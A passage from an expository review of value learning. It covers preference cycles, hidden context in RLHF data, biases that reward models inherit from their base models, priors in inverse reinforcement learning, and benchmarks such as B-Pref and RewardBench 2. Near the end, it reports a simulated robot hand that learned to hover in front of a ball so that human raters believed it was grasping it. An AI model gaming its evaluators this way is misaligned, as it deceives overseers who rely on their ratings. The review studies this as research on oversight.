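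The chance of a cycle depends much more on the number of options than on the number of people. With three options, it stays below 9 percent however many people rank them at random. Thirty options can be divided into ten separate triples, and the chance that none of these is a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰, or 56 percent. With 300 options and 100 triples, that chance falls to 0.3 percent.

Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for the Luce model, in which each answer has a weight that reflects its popularity. A person picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. If there are at least three people and the weights stay within fixed limits, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Unequal weights make cycles much rarer, though. For three people and three answers, the chance of a cycle is 1 in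 40 if the weights are 4, 2 and 1, and about 1 in 14,000 if they are 100, 10 and 1. Most cycles will therefore be among answers of similar popularity.

The theorem also keeps the number of people fixed while the answers multiply, and this matters more than it may seem. In the whole population that the Luce model describes, the share of people who prefer answer i to answer j is

λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ),

where λ is an answer's weight. This is the Boltzmann formula with a reward of ln λ, so a reward model can represent the population's preferences perfectly. For any fixed set of answers with different weights, the cycles would disappear as the panel of raters grew. Under the theorem's own assumptions, then, a reward model can't match every majority in a small panel, but it can match the population that the panel came from.

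Under the theorem, a reward model also fails if there is even one cycle among thousands of answers. The model has to get only one of the cycle's three majorities wrong, and this may not affect which answer it rates highest. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats them all.

### Do people rank at random?

Majority preferences among voters rarely form cycles. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) analysed surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which people had rated up to nine parties or candidates. A cycle left only one election, Peru's 2011 presidential election, without an overall winner, and this cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups. Of the 8,099 triples of parties or candidates, five were cycles, whereas random ranking would have produced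 about 700.

Barbaro and Kurella tested the random-ranking premise and rejected it for 1,422 of 1,429 parties and candidates. People tended to give lower ratings to parties further from them on a left-right scale. If everyone preferred the nearer of two parties on one such scale, cycles would be impossible. Real opinions were more complicated, and describing the ratings took three dimensions in about half of the elections, but cycles were still very rare.

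*An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001), cited by Liu and colleagues, reports a cycle in a poll on Danish voters' preferred prime minister. Cycles may be more common in small groups. *BallotRank* (2026) examines 22,309 polls from a free online voting service and finds that 26 percent had no option that beat all the others. Only two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had no such winner. Some of the online polls may have had ties rather than cycles, since those with a winner had only 33 ballots on average.

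*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) analyzes a collection that includes votes, sports results and city rankings. In 86 percent of cases, one option beat all the others. In another 8 percent, at least one option was unbeaten but tied. In the remaining 6 percent, every option lost to some other, which requires a cycle. For city rankings, that last share was 35 percent.

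People who rate language-model answers are probably more like the online voters than a national electorate, because each prompt has few raters and a model can produce any number of answers. The rate of 5 in 8,099 could therefore be much too low for them, but this is hard to check.

### Counting cycles in language-model data

Many preference datasets can't contain a cycle, because a cycle needs at least three answers to the same prompt. HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, has only two answers for each conversation.

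*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million comparisons of answers to about 300,000 questions. Nearly all the comparisons come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. Ranking by score can't produce a cycle, so a search of these comparisons would find none even if the voters' preferences were cyclic.

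Few recent studies of cycles measure how often human majorities form them, and the three described here do not. Jahan and colleagues examine whether language models' preferences form cycles when the models act as judges. Such cycles need not be careless errors, because a model can switch between several consistent rankings, which produce cycles when researchers pool its answers, according to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). *Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds widespread cycles when language models are the candidates and measures such as accuracy and running time are the voters.

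### Noise and missing comparisons

Even with three answers per prompt, the way researchers collect comparisons can create cycles. If three people each rank three equally popular answers, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. If each pair of answers goes to a different person instead, the results are like three coin tosses. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so the chance rises to 1 in 4.

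More raters help prevent false cycles, but a study can need a lot of raters. Suppose 52 percent of people prefer answer A to B, 52 percent prefer B to C and 54 percent prefer A to C, so there is no cycle. With 25 different raters for each pair, the majority results will still form a cycle about 23 percent of the time. With 2,500 for each pair, this will happen less than 0.1 percent of the time.

Small samples can also hide a real cycle. If a third of the population agrees with Mara, a third with Tom and a third with Ines, there is a cycle with majorities of two to one. But a random panel of three people will show it only if it includes one person with each ranking, which happens 22 percent of the time. Otherwise at least two members share a ranking, and the panel's majorities look consistent. Regenwetter and colleagues (2002) use the term misrepresentation for cases where the majority preferences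 in a sample differ from those in the population.

Missing comparisons also hide cycles. If people choose fruit over cake and cake over a bun, but never compare the bun with fruit, a reward model will rate fruit above the bun, even if people would choose the bun over fruit.

Complete rankings from the same people are much more reliable, even when majorities are narrow. In survey data on the 2017 Dutch election, the liberal party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the GreenLeft by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle, but only 50 of the 938 respondents strictly ranked the GreenLeft above the VVD and the VVD above D66. Barbaro and Kurella also drew 10,000 random resamples of the respondents for each election. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the resamples contained a cycle. This check isn't possible on a dataset that has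 only one comparison per prompt.

### Finer features and contradictory majorities

A reward model doesn't score answers directly. It first turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then computes a score from the list. Two answers with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that a more detailed embedding can therefore hurt as well as help, because it lets the model distinguish answers whose majorities form a cycle. (They describe Liu and colleagues' theorem as a result about adding annotators, but it is about adding answers.)

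They measure how much worse a reward model predicts people's comparisons than a perfect predictor would, and split this excess loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same. The agreement cost comes from having to describe the remaining preferences with a single score per answer. Their main theorem gives a lower bound:

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²P.

Here e is the average squared error in the predicted probabilities that comes from the embedding alone, and ℓ is ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). P is the chance that three random answers form a cycle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least a chosen margin δ, with less weight on cycles that include a very one-sided majority. A more detailed embedding can only reduce e and raise a lower bound on P.

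They illustrate this with three answers that have two yes-or-no features and form a cycle with two-to-one majorities. If the embedding contains only the first feature, the first and third answers look identical. If it contains both, the model can tell all three apart, but the best it can do is give them equal scores. Working through the example gives these values:

| Features in the embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total excess loss | Theorem's lower bound |
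|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Both | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.012 |

The second feature moves the loss from one column to the other without changing the total. If each embedding keeps all the distinctions of the one before it, the best possible total can't get worse, because a reward model can always ignore an extra feature.

Dong and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data and on people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers. As the embeddings grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement loss rose, as the theory predicts. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size. Since extra features can't worsen the best possible fit, any rise beyond that size probably comes from how they fitted or restricted the rewards.

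A rising agreement cost doesn't prove that cycles exist either. If 60 percent of people prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer B to C and 60 percent prefer A to C, the majorities don't form a cycle. But under the Boltzmann formula, the first two figures imply that 69 percent should prefer A to C, so there is still an agreement cost. Counting cycles would have separated the two causes, but the experiments didn't do this.

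### Averages that hide disagreement

A reward model can misrepresent what people want even when the preference data contain no cycles. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects a comparison but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater was, what instructions they were following or whether they were tired.

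With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the usual method of training a reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another one. An answer can therefore come first without being the majority's choice. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five raters rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, and the other three raters rank them 3, 1, 2. Answer 3 beats each of the others by three to two, so it wins 60 percent of its comparisons. All five raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and two prefer it to answer 3, so it wins 70 percent and the reward model ranks it first. Such conflicts may be uncommon, since 93 percent of Borda winners in Barbaro and Kurella's elections also beat every rival by majority.

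The more serious problem is that comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing this information and 20 percent gain 20, the average user gains 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but the reward model learns to leave the information out because 80 percent of comparisons go against it.

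If the low-income students gained only 2, the average would be −0.4 and leaving the information out would be right by this standard, but the comparisons would be exactly the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. Recovering it is possible under some added assumptions, for example if hidden context affects every answer with the same kind of independent random noise. The Pell Grant case doesn't fit this assumption, because income matters much more for some answers than for others.

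The average isn't necessarily the right standard. Maximising it would give great influence to anyone with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Choosing between the average, the majority and the Borda count is a normative decision that can't be derived from the comparisons.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" tests whether a reward model can at least detect hidden context, meaning information that affects raters' choices but that the model doesn't see. In the HH-RLHF dataset, half of the comparisons are about which answer is more helpful and half are about which is less harmful. The paper trains models on these comparisons without telling them which question the rater had answered. The models give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. The paper then calculates r²,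 the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. A low r² suggests that something hidden is affecting the comparisons. The paper tests two versions of the method, which represent the range of scores in different ways.

| Comparisons used for training | r², bell-curve version | r², version with fixed score levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
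| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two questions lowered r² in both versions, so the method detected a disagreement that the researchers knew was there. The r² value is harder to interpret when nobody knows in advance whether raters disagree, because 0.53 came from mixed questions in one version and from a single question in the other. A low r² also doesn't show whether raters have different values or make inconsistent mistakes, since Siththaranjan and colleagues count both as hidden context. This is the same ambiguity between planner and reward described earlier, but across many people.

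Detecting the disagreement was still useful. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time. Scoring each answer by the pessimistic end of its range cut this to 20 percent in one version and 13 percent in the other, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. This method is a choice to be cautious when raters disagree, and it works without knowing which raters were right.

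### Reward models and independent judgements

Another approach is to compare finished reward models with human judgements from other sources. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten leading open reward models. They first had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two models from the same developer, one gave its top scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", while the other scored "freedom" highest.

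Christian and colleagues took human rankings from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. About 12,500 people had made 1.8 million comparisons of some 7,500 items. The researchers prompted the reward models for the greatest "thing, person, or concept" and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.29 between models and people, and 0.55 between models. Ignoring ties, a model's ranking matched the human ranking on about 65 percent of pairs and another model's ranking on about 78 percent.

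People and the models ranked some terms very differently. "Universe" ranked first with people but 320th on average with the models. "Black people" ranked around 200th with people and 6,591st with the models. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful answers caused this second gap, because the names of minority groups often appear in answers that raters reject.

The low agreement with people is weak evidence that the models have learned the wrong values. The visitors saw pictures and compared two things, while the models scored replies to a question. Someone could rank the universe above hope and still think "hope" the better reply. The visitors were also volunteers rather than a representative sample. The website pools their choices into one score per item, so its ranking has the same problems with cycles and hidden context as a reward model. Christian and colleagues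 couldn't check for either problem because they had no data on individual users.

The disagreement between models is more informative, because they were all given the same question. If two models are supposed to represent the same ranking but put a pair in opposite orders, at least one of them must be wrong about that pair. The models disagreed on about 22 percent of pairs, so they must on average get at least 11 percent wrong, whatever the true ranking is. Agreement doesn't show that the models are right, because all ten could share a mistake. They are all based on just two families of language models, Gemma and Llama, and seem to have inherited some of their biases from these.

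## Choosing a prior and checking where it comes from

When two explanations of Mara's behaviour predict exactly the same lunches, the learner's answer depends on its prior, the weight it gave each explanation before seeing any data. A prior can be an explicit formula or the starting point of a search. In Shah and colleagues' grids, for example, joint learning inferred useful rewards only when it had a near-optimal start. A set of training examples can also act as a prior, as can the language model from which a developer builds a reward model.

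| Prior | What it assumes | What it rules out | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | The true planner-reward pair has one of the shortest descriptions | Needlessly complicated pairs | Compare description lengths on records of human choices |
| Near-optimal behaviour | People mostly do what is best for them | Sign-reversed pairs | Measure people's regret in tasks with an assigned reward |
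| Some rewards known in advance | New people act on their wants as the people in the examples did | Pairs unlike any in the examples | Train on one group of people or tasks and test on another |
| A language model's guesses | What people write about wants and mistakes is roughly right | Readings that most writers would find absurd | Check the guesses against assigned rewards, and swap in a different language model |

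### Why simplicity works elsewhere

Ordinary machine learning also has no-free-lunch theorems. In 1996 David Wolpert proved one about programs that learn to sort examples into two classes. Averaged over every possible way of labelling the examples, all such programs label half of the unseen ones correctly.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that this average has little to do with real data, because nearly all the datasets in it have no pattern. At most about one string of bits in a million has a description 21 or more bits shorter than itself. Real data are much more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on images and on tables of data, and used the networks to compress the labels. With n labels, the number of bits needed per label is at most

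L / ln 2 + (K + 2 log₂ K + c) / n,

where L is the network's average log loss, K is the length of its own description in bits and c is a small constant. On most of the datasets, the labels took up far less space than random labels would have, even with the network included.

Neural networks also seem to be biased toward simple patterns. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights tended to produce simple sequences.

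A preference for simplicity therefore gets around Wolpert's theorem in practice. Suppose Mara has taken cake for 99 days. Two possible 100-day records start this way, one ending with cake and the other with fruit. "Cake every day" has a shorter description than "cake for 99 days, then fruit", so a simplicity prior favours cake, and her choice at lunch on day 100 will show whether that prediction was right.

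The same preference doesn't get around Theorem 1, because the theorem holds for each policy separately, however regular, rather than for an average over possible behaviours. A learner can use the regularity of Mara's behaviour to predict it, but not to work out which parts reflect what Mara wants and which are mistakes.

A physicist could also explain the whole history of the universe without any laws, by listing every event as an initial condition, but that list would not predict the results of new experiments, as real laws do. A physicist who knew the result of every possible experiment would have nothing left to predict, while a learner that knew what Mara would do in every possible situation would still have to decide which of her choices were mistakes.

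Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This would exclude the three degenerate pairs, because each has one trivial part. But someone could divide the possible situations into two groups, and use the indifferent planner with a reward of zero in one and the greedy planner with R_π in the other. Both parts would then be complex, and we would still learn nothing sensible from them about what the person wants.

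### Measuring description length

Conjecture 9 is that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the simplest one. Nobody can compute the quantities involved, but Goldblum and colleagues' method offers a substitute, because any trained and compressed model gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest description.

Researchers could fit two models to the same record of human choices. One would be an unrestricted network that only predicts behaviour, and the other would consist of a reward function and a planner with some known biases. Suppose the network takes 20,000 bits to describe and has a log loss of 0.50 per choice, while the planner and reward function take 5,000 bits and have a log loss of 0.52. The total lengths, including the bits needed to correct each model's predictions, would be:

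| Choices in the record | Unrestricted network | Planner and reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 92,000 bits | 80,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 741,000 bits | 755,000 bits |

The planner and reward function give the shorter description of the small record, but the network gives the shorter description of the large one, so researchers would need to report how the comparison changes as the record grows. If the planner and reward function kept giving the shorter description, that would be some evidence against the conjecture for this kind of choice. If the network did, the conjecture might be true, or the researchers might have left out an important bias. Both totals are only upper limits, and no general method can prove that a much shorter description of a long record doesn't exist.

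This comparison also doesn't show whether the fitted pair is the reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they support the conjecture by arguing that these judgements contain a lot of information that behaviour doesn't. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to specify its strength for every product and every person.

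A more direct test would measure the judgements themselves. Judges could label each of 10,000 recorded choices as a mistake or not, and researchers could search for the shortest program that works out the labels from the choices. If the judges call 15 percent of the choices mistakes, listing the labels without using the behaviour takes about 6,100 bits. If a 500-bit program reproduced nearly all the labels, including those for new choices, the judgements would add much less information to the behaviour than Armstrong and Mindermann suppose. If good programs always left thousands of bits unexplained, their conjecture would look more plausible.

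Even the first result wouldn't justify using the simplicity prior, because an extra 500 bits would still make the sensible pair's weight negligible, and the prior couldn't exclude the sign-reversed pair. The test would also cover only these judges' idea of rationality.

### Near-optimal behaviour and known rewards

Assuming that people act nearly optimally rules out the sign-reversed pair, in which Mara always picks the dessert she likes less, but on its own it doesn't rule out the other degenerate pairs. R_π rewards Mara for whatever she does, so under it she never makes a mistake. If the reward is always zero, every policy is optimal. Both reward functions fit the assumption better than her true one does, because under her true one she chooses badly every day.

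The assumption that people are close to optimal must therefore be combined with a restriction on what they can want. In Shah and colleagues' grids, rewards were attached to squares, not moves, so the learner couldn't reward every move that the demonstrator made. Experimenters can check how close to optimal people are in any task with an assigned reward, but people who plan well in one task, such as choosing delivery routes, may plan badly in another, such as choosing lunches.

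A learner that knows some rewards in advance doesn't need a theory of how people plan. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough examples and a flexible enough network, their method infers the average of the true rewards behind each kind of behaviour in its training data, so the training data are the prior. Suppose that 80 percent of the training diners who always take cake are better off on cake days by 1, and the other 20 percent are worse off by 1. The learner will infer that a cake day is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 more to anyone who always takes cake, and it will serve cake to Mara. In a canteen where the proportions are reversed, the correct average is −0.6. The learner can't discover this from the lunches, because both kinds of diner behave identically.

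The examples also have to cover enough situations. In one test, simulated robot arms circled a point away from the goal, and the learner had to infer the goal. On a scale where 1 means that the trained robot reaches the goal, the robot scored 0.50 when the learner had 80 training tasks with 100 labelled states each, and 0.93 with 1,280 tasks and 10,000 labelled states each. When the robot had to pick up an object and place it at the goal, the scores were 0.02 and 0.78. Most failures came from gaps in the labelled states. The learner sometimes inferred high rewards in these gaps, and the robot then went there.

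A simulator supplied all these labels. For people, the obvious source of labels is tasks with assigned rewards, but this again raises the question of whether people pursue what they want in the same way they pursue points.

### How people read one another

People work out what others want every day, and they seem to do it well. If Mara sighs at an empty cake tray, a friend will conclude that she wanted cake. Mara will agree, and the friend can predict what she will do when the tray is full again. A natural objection is that the theorems can't be right if people so easily do what the theorems rule out.

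Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorems apply to people as well as machines, so people must be adding assumptions when they infer what someone wants. Armstrong thinks evolution built in many of these assumptions. People have similar mental machinery for inferring wants and using them to predict behaviour. Mara applies the same machinery to herself, so she and her friend usually agree about what she wants.

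This answers the objection because it explains both the agreement and the successful predictions. But Armstrong and Mindermann also write that people don't learn these assumptions from observations, which goes further than their proof. Theorem 1 implies that behaviour can't show which assumptions are correct. People could still learn many of them from parents, stories and arguments.

Banerjee and colleagues describe a 2009 proposal from psychology that people understand each other through inverse planning, using Bayes' rule and a model of others as rational. The main assumption in this theory is that people are rational, and most inverse reinforcement learning assumes something similar.

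Observers can share this assumption even where it is inaccurate. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied 9,831 choices between gambles, each made by at least 15 people. People's choices correlated only 0.48 with which gamble had the higher average payoff. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, predicted much more rational choices. When it reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the higher average payoff and 0.61 with people's actual choices. When asked about monkeys instead, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people had done.

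Liu and colleagues then gave language models 47 cases in which a person chose one of several sets of objects, and asked what the person preferred. GPT-4o misjudged how people choose between gambles, but its answers about these preferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human observers.

The figure of 0.48 somewhat exaggerates human irrationality. Someone who takes a guaranteed $5 over a 50% chance of $11 may simply dislike risk. The figure also compares percentages of people with a yes-or-no answer, so even slight noise in people's choices would keep the correlation below 1. Still, observers who share a false assumption can agree almost perfectly, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

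A more informative test would track how disagreement changes as observers learn more. Researchers could show people in several countries either one of Mara's lunches or a hundred, and ask whether taking cake was a mistake. If those who saw one lunch disagreed and those who saw a hundred agreed, the agreement would come largely from her behaviour, as the objection implies. If people still disagreed after a hundred lunches, they probably started with different assumptions. Agreement among people with very different upbringings would support Armstrong's view that the assumptions are built in. Researchers could also measure accuracy by having the observers watch players with assigned rewards.

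The evidence suggests that assumptions matter and that not all of them are inborn. Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and attributed this to cultural ideas about what a person is rather than to differences in experience or information. Asking people about themselves doesn't always help. Schuman and Ludwig (1983) found that the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

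In Evans and colleagues' test with donuts and a cafe, people split almost evenly over which the agent preferred, though Schwarzer and colleagues cite their work as evidence that people have little trouble allowing for each other's irrationality. People seem to agree much less when they have to separate a temptation from a preference than when they see someone shouting and throwing punches, whom nearly everyone can tell is angry. Yet separating temptations from preferences is where their judgments would be most useful for value learning.

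### What reward models inherit

A reward model usually starts as a language model, called its base model. Among the ten reward models described earlier, the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the differences in how they ranked words.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated where these differences come from. They gave the same ten models 54 slightly differently worded prompts, half asking for the best thing in the world and half for the worst. They looked at how the models ranked words from a dictionary that psychologists use to study two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion covers relationships ("love", "family").

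Models based on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models based on Gemma did when answering the positive prompts. The pattern reversed for the negative prompts. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings follow bell curves, a random result from the family with the higher average is higher than one from the other family about 61 percent of the time. On average, both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-ranked answers, with five and none for the Gemma models and 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama models.

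This comparison alone can't show that the base model is the cause, because the models also differed in size and came from several developers. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama models had more than eight billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the language models themselves and found the same pattern in the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models gave to the words, even in versions that had no instruction training.

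They also trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. In each experiment, both had the same data and training settings. One dataset had about 77,000 comparisons, and they took samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another.

With the 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed at first, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. The choice of dataset made little difference. More data helped, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap. Two other results were less encouraging:

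- A third base model, Qwen, favoured communion even more than Gemma did. Its gap from the other two remained after training on about 100,000 comparisons.
- Another group's reward models still had a large gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities, though, which may also preserve its biases.

The training experiments seem to use one prompt and one run per setting, so the figure of 100,000 is only a rough guide. Christian and colleagues also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, which may have limited how far each model could move from its starting point.

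The experiment shows the effect of a prior because the models learned different rewards from the same data and training settings. People comparing chatbot answers rarely have to choose between freedom and love, so the base model largely determined how the reward model ranked the two. The experiment doesn't show which ranking is better, because it had no correct ranking to compare them with.

Part of this gap also comes from a shortage of data, since it shrank as the number of comparisons grew. More data wouldn't reduce the ambiguity about Mara's planner. Researchers can check for this difference by training models from several starting points and plotting their disagreement against the amount of data. Disagreement that disappears as the data grows came from a shortage of data, but disagreement that levels off could come from an ambiguity in the data or a limit of the training method. The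 result for Qwen could have either of these last two causes.

The base model can influence a chatbot twice. In the usual method, the trained chatbot gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability proportional to

π(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)),

where π is the original language model, r is the reward model and β sets the strength of the training. Developers often limit how far the chatbot moves from π, and they may know that this preserves some of its biases. They would still have to look for the biases that enter through r.

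### Language models as priors over goals

Some researchers deliberately use a language model's knowledge of people as a prior. *Residual Reward Models*, a 2025 paper on robot learning, tests this directly. A language model writes a reward function for a task without seeing the official one. The researchers leave that function unchanged, and the robot's learner adds a correction based on comparisons between clips.

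On a set of robot-arm tasks, the language model's reward function was the best of three priors. But on a task that involved moving forward, it was worse than a crude rule that rewarded keeping the body upright. The language model had picked the right quantities (speed, posture and height) but combined them in a way that rewarded staying still, and the learner had to unlearn this before it could make progress. A prior written by a language model can therefore use the right quantities and still reward the wrong behavior.

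In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) let the language model revise its guesses. It writes candidate reward functions as code, and an evolutionary search improves them until they fit an expert's behaviour. On simulated robots, a simple game world and Android phone tasks, the resulting rewards were accurate and trained capable agents. People can also read the code and notice an absurd reward, which is much harder with a neural network. But the demonstrators were experts, so the method rarely had to separate what they wanted from their mistakes. The language model's training data may also have included reward functions for well-known tasks, so newly invented tasks would better test what it can infer.

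*Masked IRL* (2025) relies less on the language model. A person gives a robot a command along with a demonstration, and the language model identifies which parts of the situation matter. This could rule out many reward functions that fit the demonstration by accident. It doesn't help with an unknown planner, because the method assumes the standard maximum-entropy model of behaviour when it fits the reward.

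A language model could also supply a prior over what people believe. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss a simulated robot hand that learned to hover in front of a ball, because people watching the video thought it was holding the ball and rated it highly. In their model, a person's rating of a video o is

G(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) R(ω),

where the sum runs over features ω such as "the ball is in the hand", ε is how strongly the person believes that each feature is present, and R is how much they like it. If the learner knows that the viewers believed the hand was holding the ball, it can credit the high rating to holding and not to hovering.

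Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the value of everything the robot could do if the viewers' beliefs vary enough across videos. If viewers always believed that the hand was both holding and lifting the ball, or doing neither, their ratings couldn't show which of the two they liked. The learner would also need to know ε, and Lang and Forré suggest approximating it from the internals of a large language model, though they haven't tested this. A language model that shares people's assumptions might work well, since the aim is to reproduce viewers' beliefs, including their mistakes.

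It is hard to find out what a language model assumes about people. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies models that infer a user's hidden preferences and then recommend actions, which pretrained models often do badly. With suitable training, a model can learn to make the recommendations that Bayes' rule would lead to, but this doesn't show that it used Bayes' rule to reach them. Many different beliefs lead to the same policy, and many policies lead to the same best choice. If a model recommends fruit to Mara, it may believe that she prefers fruit, or that she prefers cake but would regret eating it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to examine the model's internal beliefs as well as its recommendations.

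## Designing a benchmark that could fail

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule for comparing methods. A benchmark for value learning is useful only if a method that infers the wrong values can score badly. This is hard to ensure because a wrong reward function can predict behaviour well and even lead to good decisions until the environment changes.

### B-Pref and its simulated teachers

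Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, set out to give research on learning from comparisons the standard benchmark it lacked. They decided against using real people, who answer too slowly, and used scripts called simulated teachers. The perfect teacher always picks the clip with the higher total reward. Five others each depart from it in one way:

- The noisy teacher follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.
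- The mistaken teacher picks the worse clip 10 percent of the time.
- The short-sighted teacher gives most weight to the end of a clip. A reward 20 steps earlier counts for only 12 percent of its value.
- The skipping teacher doesn't answer if neither clip earns enough reward.
- The undecided teacher calls two clips equal if their totals are close.

A robot learns from the answers, and its score is

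normalised return = (average return of this robot) / (average return of a robot trained on the true reward).

The two methods Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and undecided teachers, but often poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, called B-Pref a promising step but objected that its errors were not based on research on cognitive biases or on human data. For example, B-Pref's short-sighted teacher neglects the start of a clip, whereas Mara ignores what happens after lunch. B-Pref provides no evidence about which error people make when they judge clips.

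Some of these errors also average out. As *Residual Reward Models* points out, the mistaken teacher gives answers that no reward function can explain. If it prefers clip A to B and B to C 90 percent of the time, the Boltzmann formula implies that it should prefer A to C 98.8 percent of the time, but it does so only 90 percent of the time. The better clip still usually wins, so enough answers reveal the true ranking, as they do with the noisy teacher. A learner can fail with these two teachers because it has too few answers or handles errors badly, but no wrong ranking of the clips fits the answers as well as the true one. These teachers therefore can't test the ambiguity between planner and reward that concerned Armstrong and Mindermann.

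### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use B-Pref's teachers. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to feedback on one clip at a time. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made the teachers' errors depend on what the clips show. One of their teachers errs more often when two clips look alike, and another when one robot strains its joints much harder than the other. In their tests, a leading method for filtering out random errors learned much less from these teachers than from ones that err at random in some settings, and methods with no filter beat it in most settings.

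These errors still come from a script. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar average scores with scripted and human answers (78.6 and 75.5), but the scores on one walking task were 108 and 91.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests the reward models behind chatbots on 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unused questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

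Malik and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict how useful a reward model is. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, the quality of their picks had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores. The scores predicted training results much less well. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots, and some high-scoring models did badly because they came from a different line of language models than the chatbot. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

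*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) includes a similar check for reward models that adapt to individual users. Its rank correlations with later performance are 0.26 and 0.37, higher than those of two alternatives. But every rank correlation in the comparison is an odd multiple of 1/35, as it would be if the paper ranked only six models. With six models, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be luck. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) instead scores six dimensions of preference separately, which can reveal weaknesses that a single total hides.

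RewardBench 2 scores accuracy partly because preferences are subjective. This makes its answers easier to check, but it also means the benchmark doesn't test whether a learner can choose between two sets of values that fit the same behaviour.

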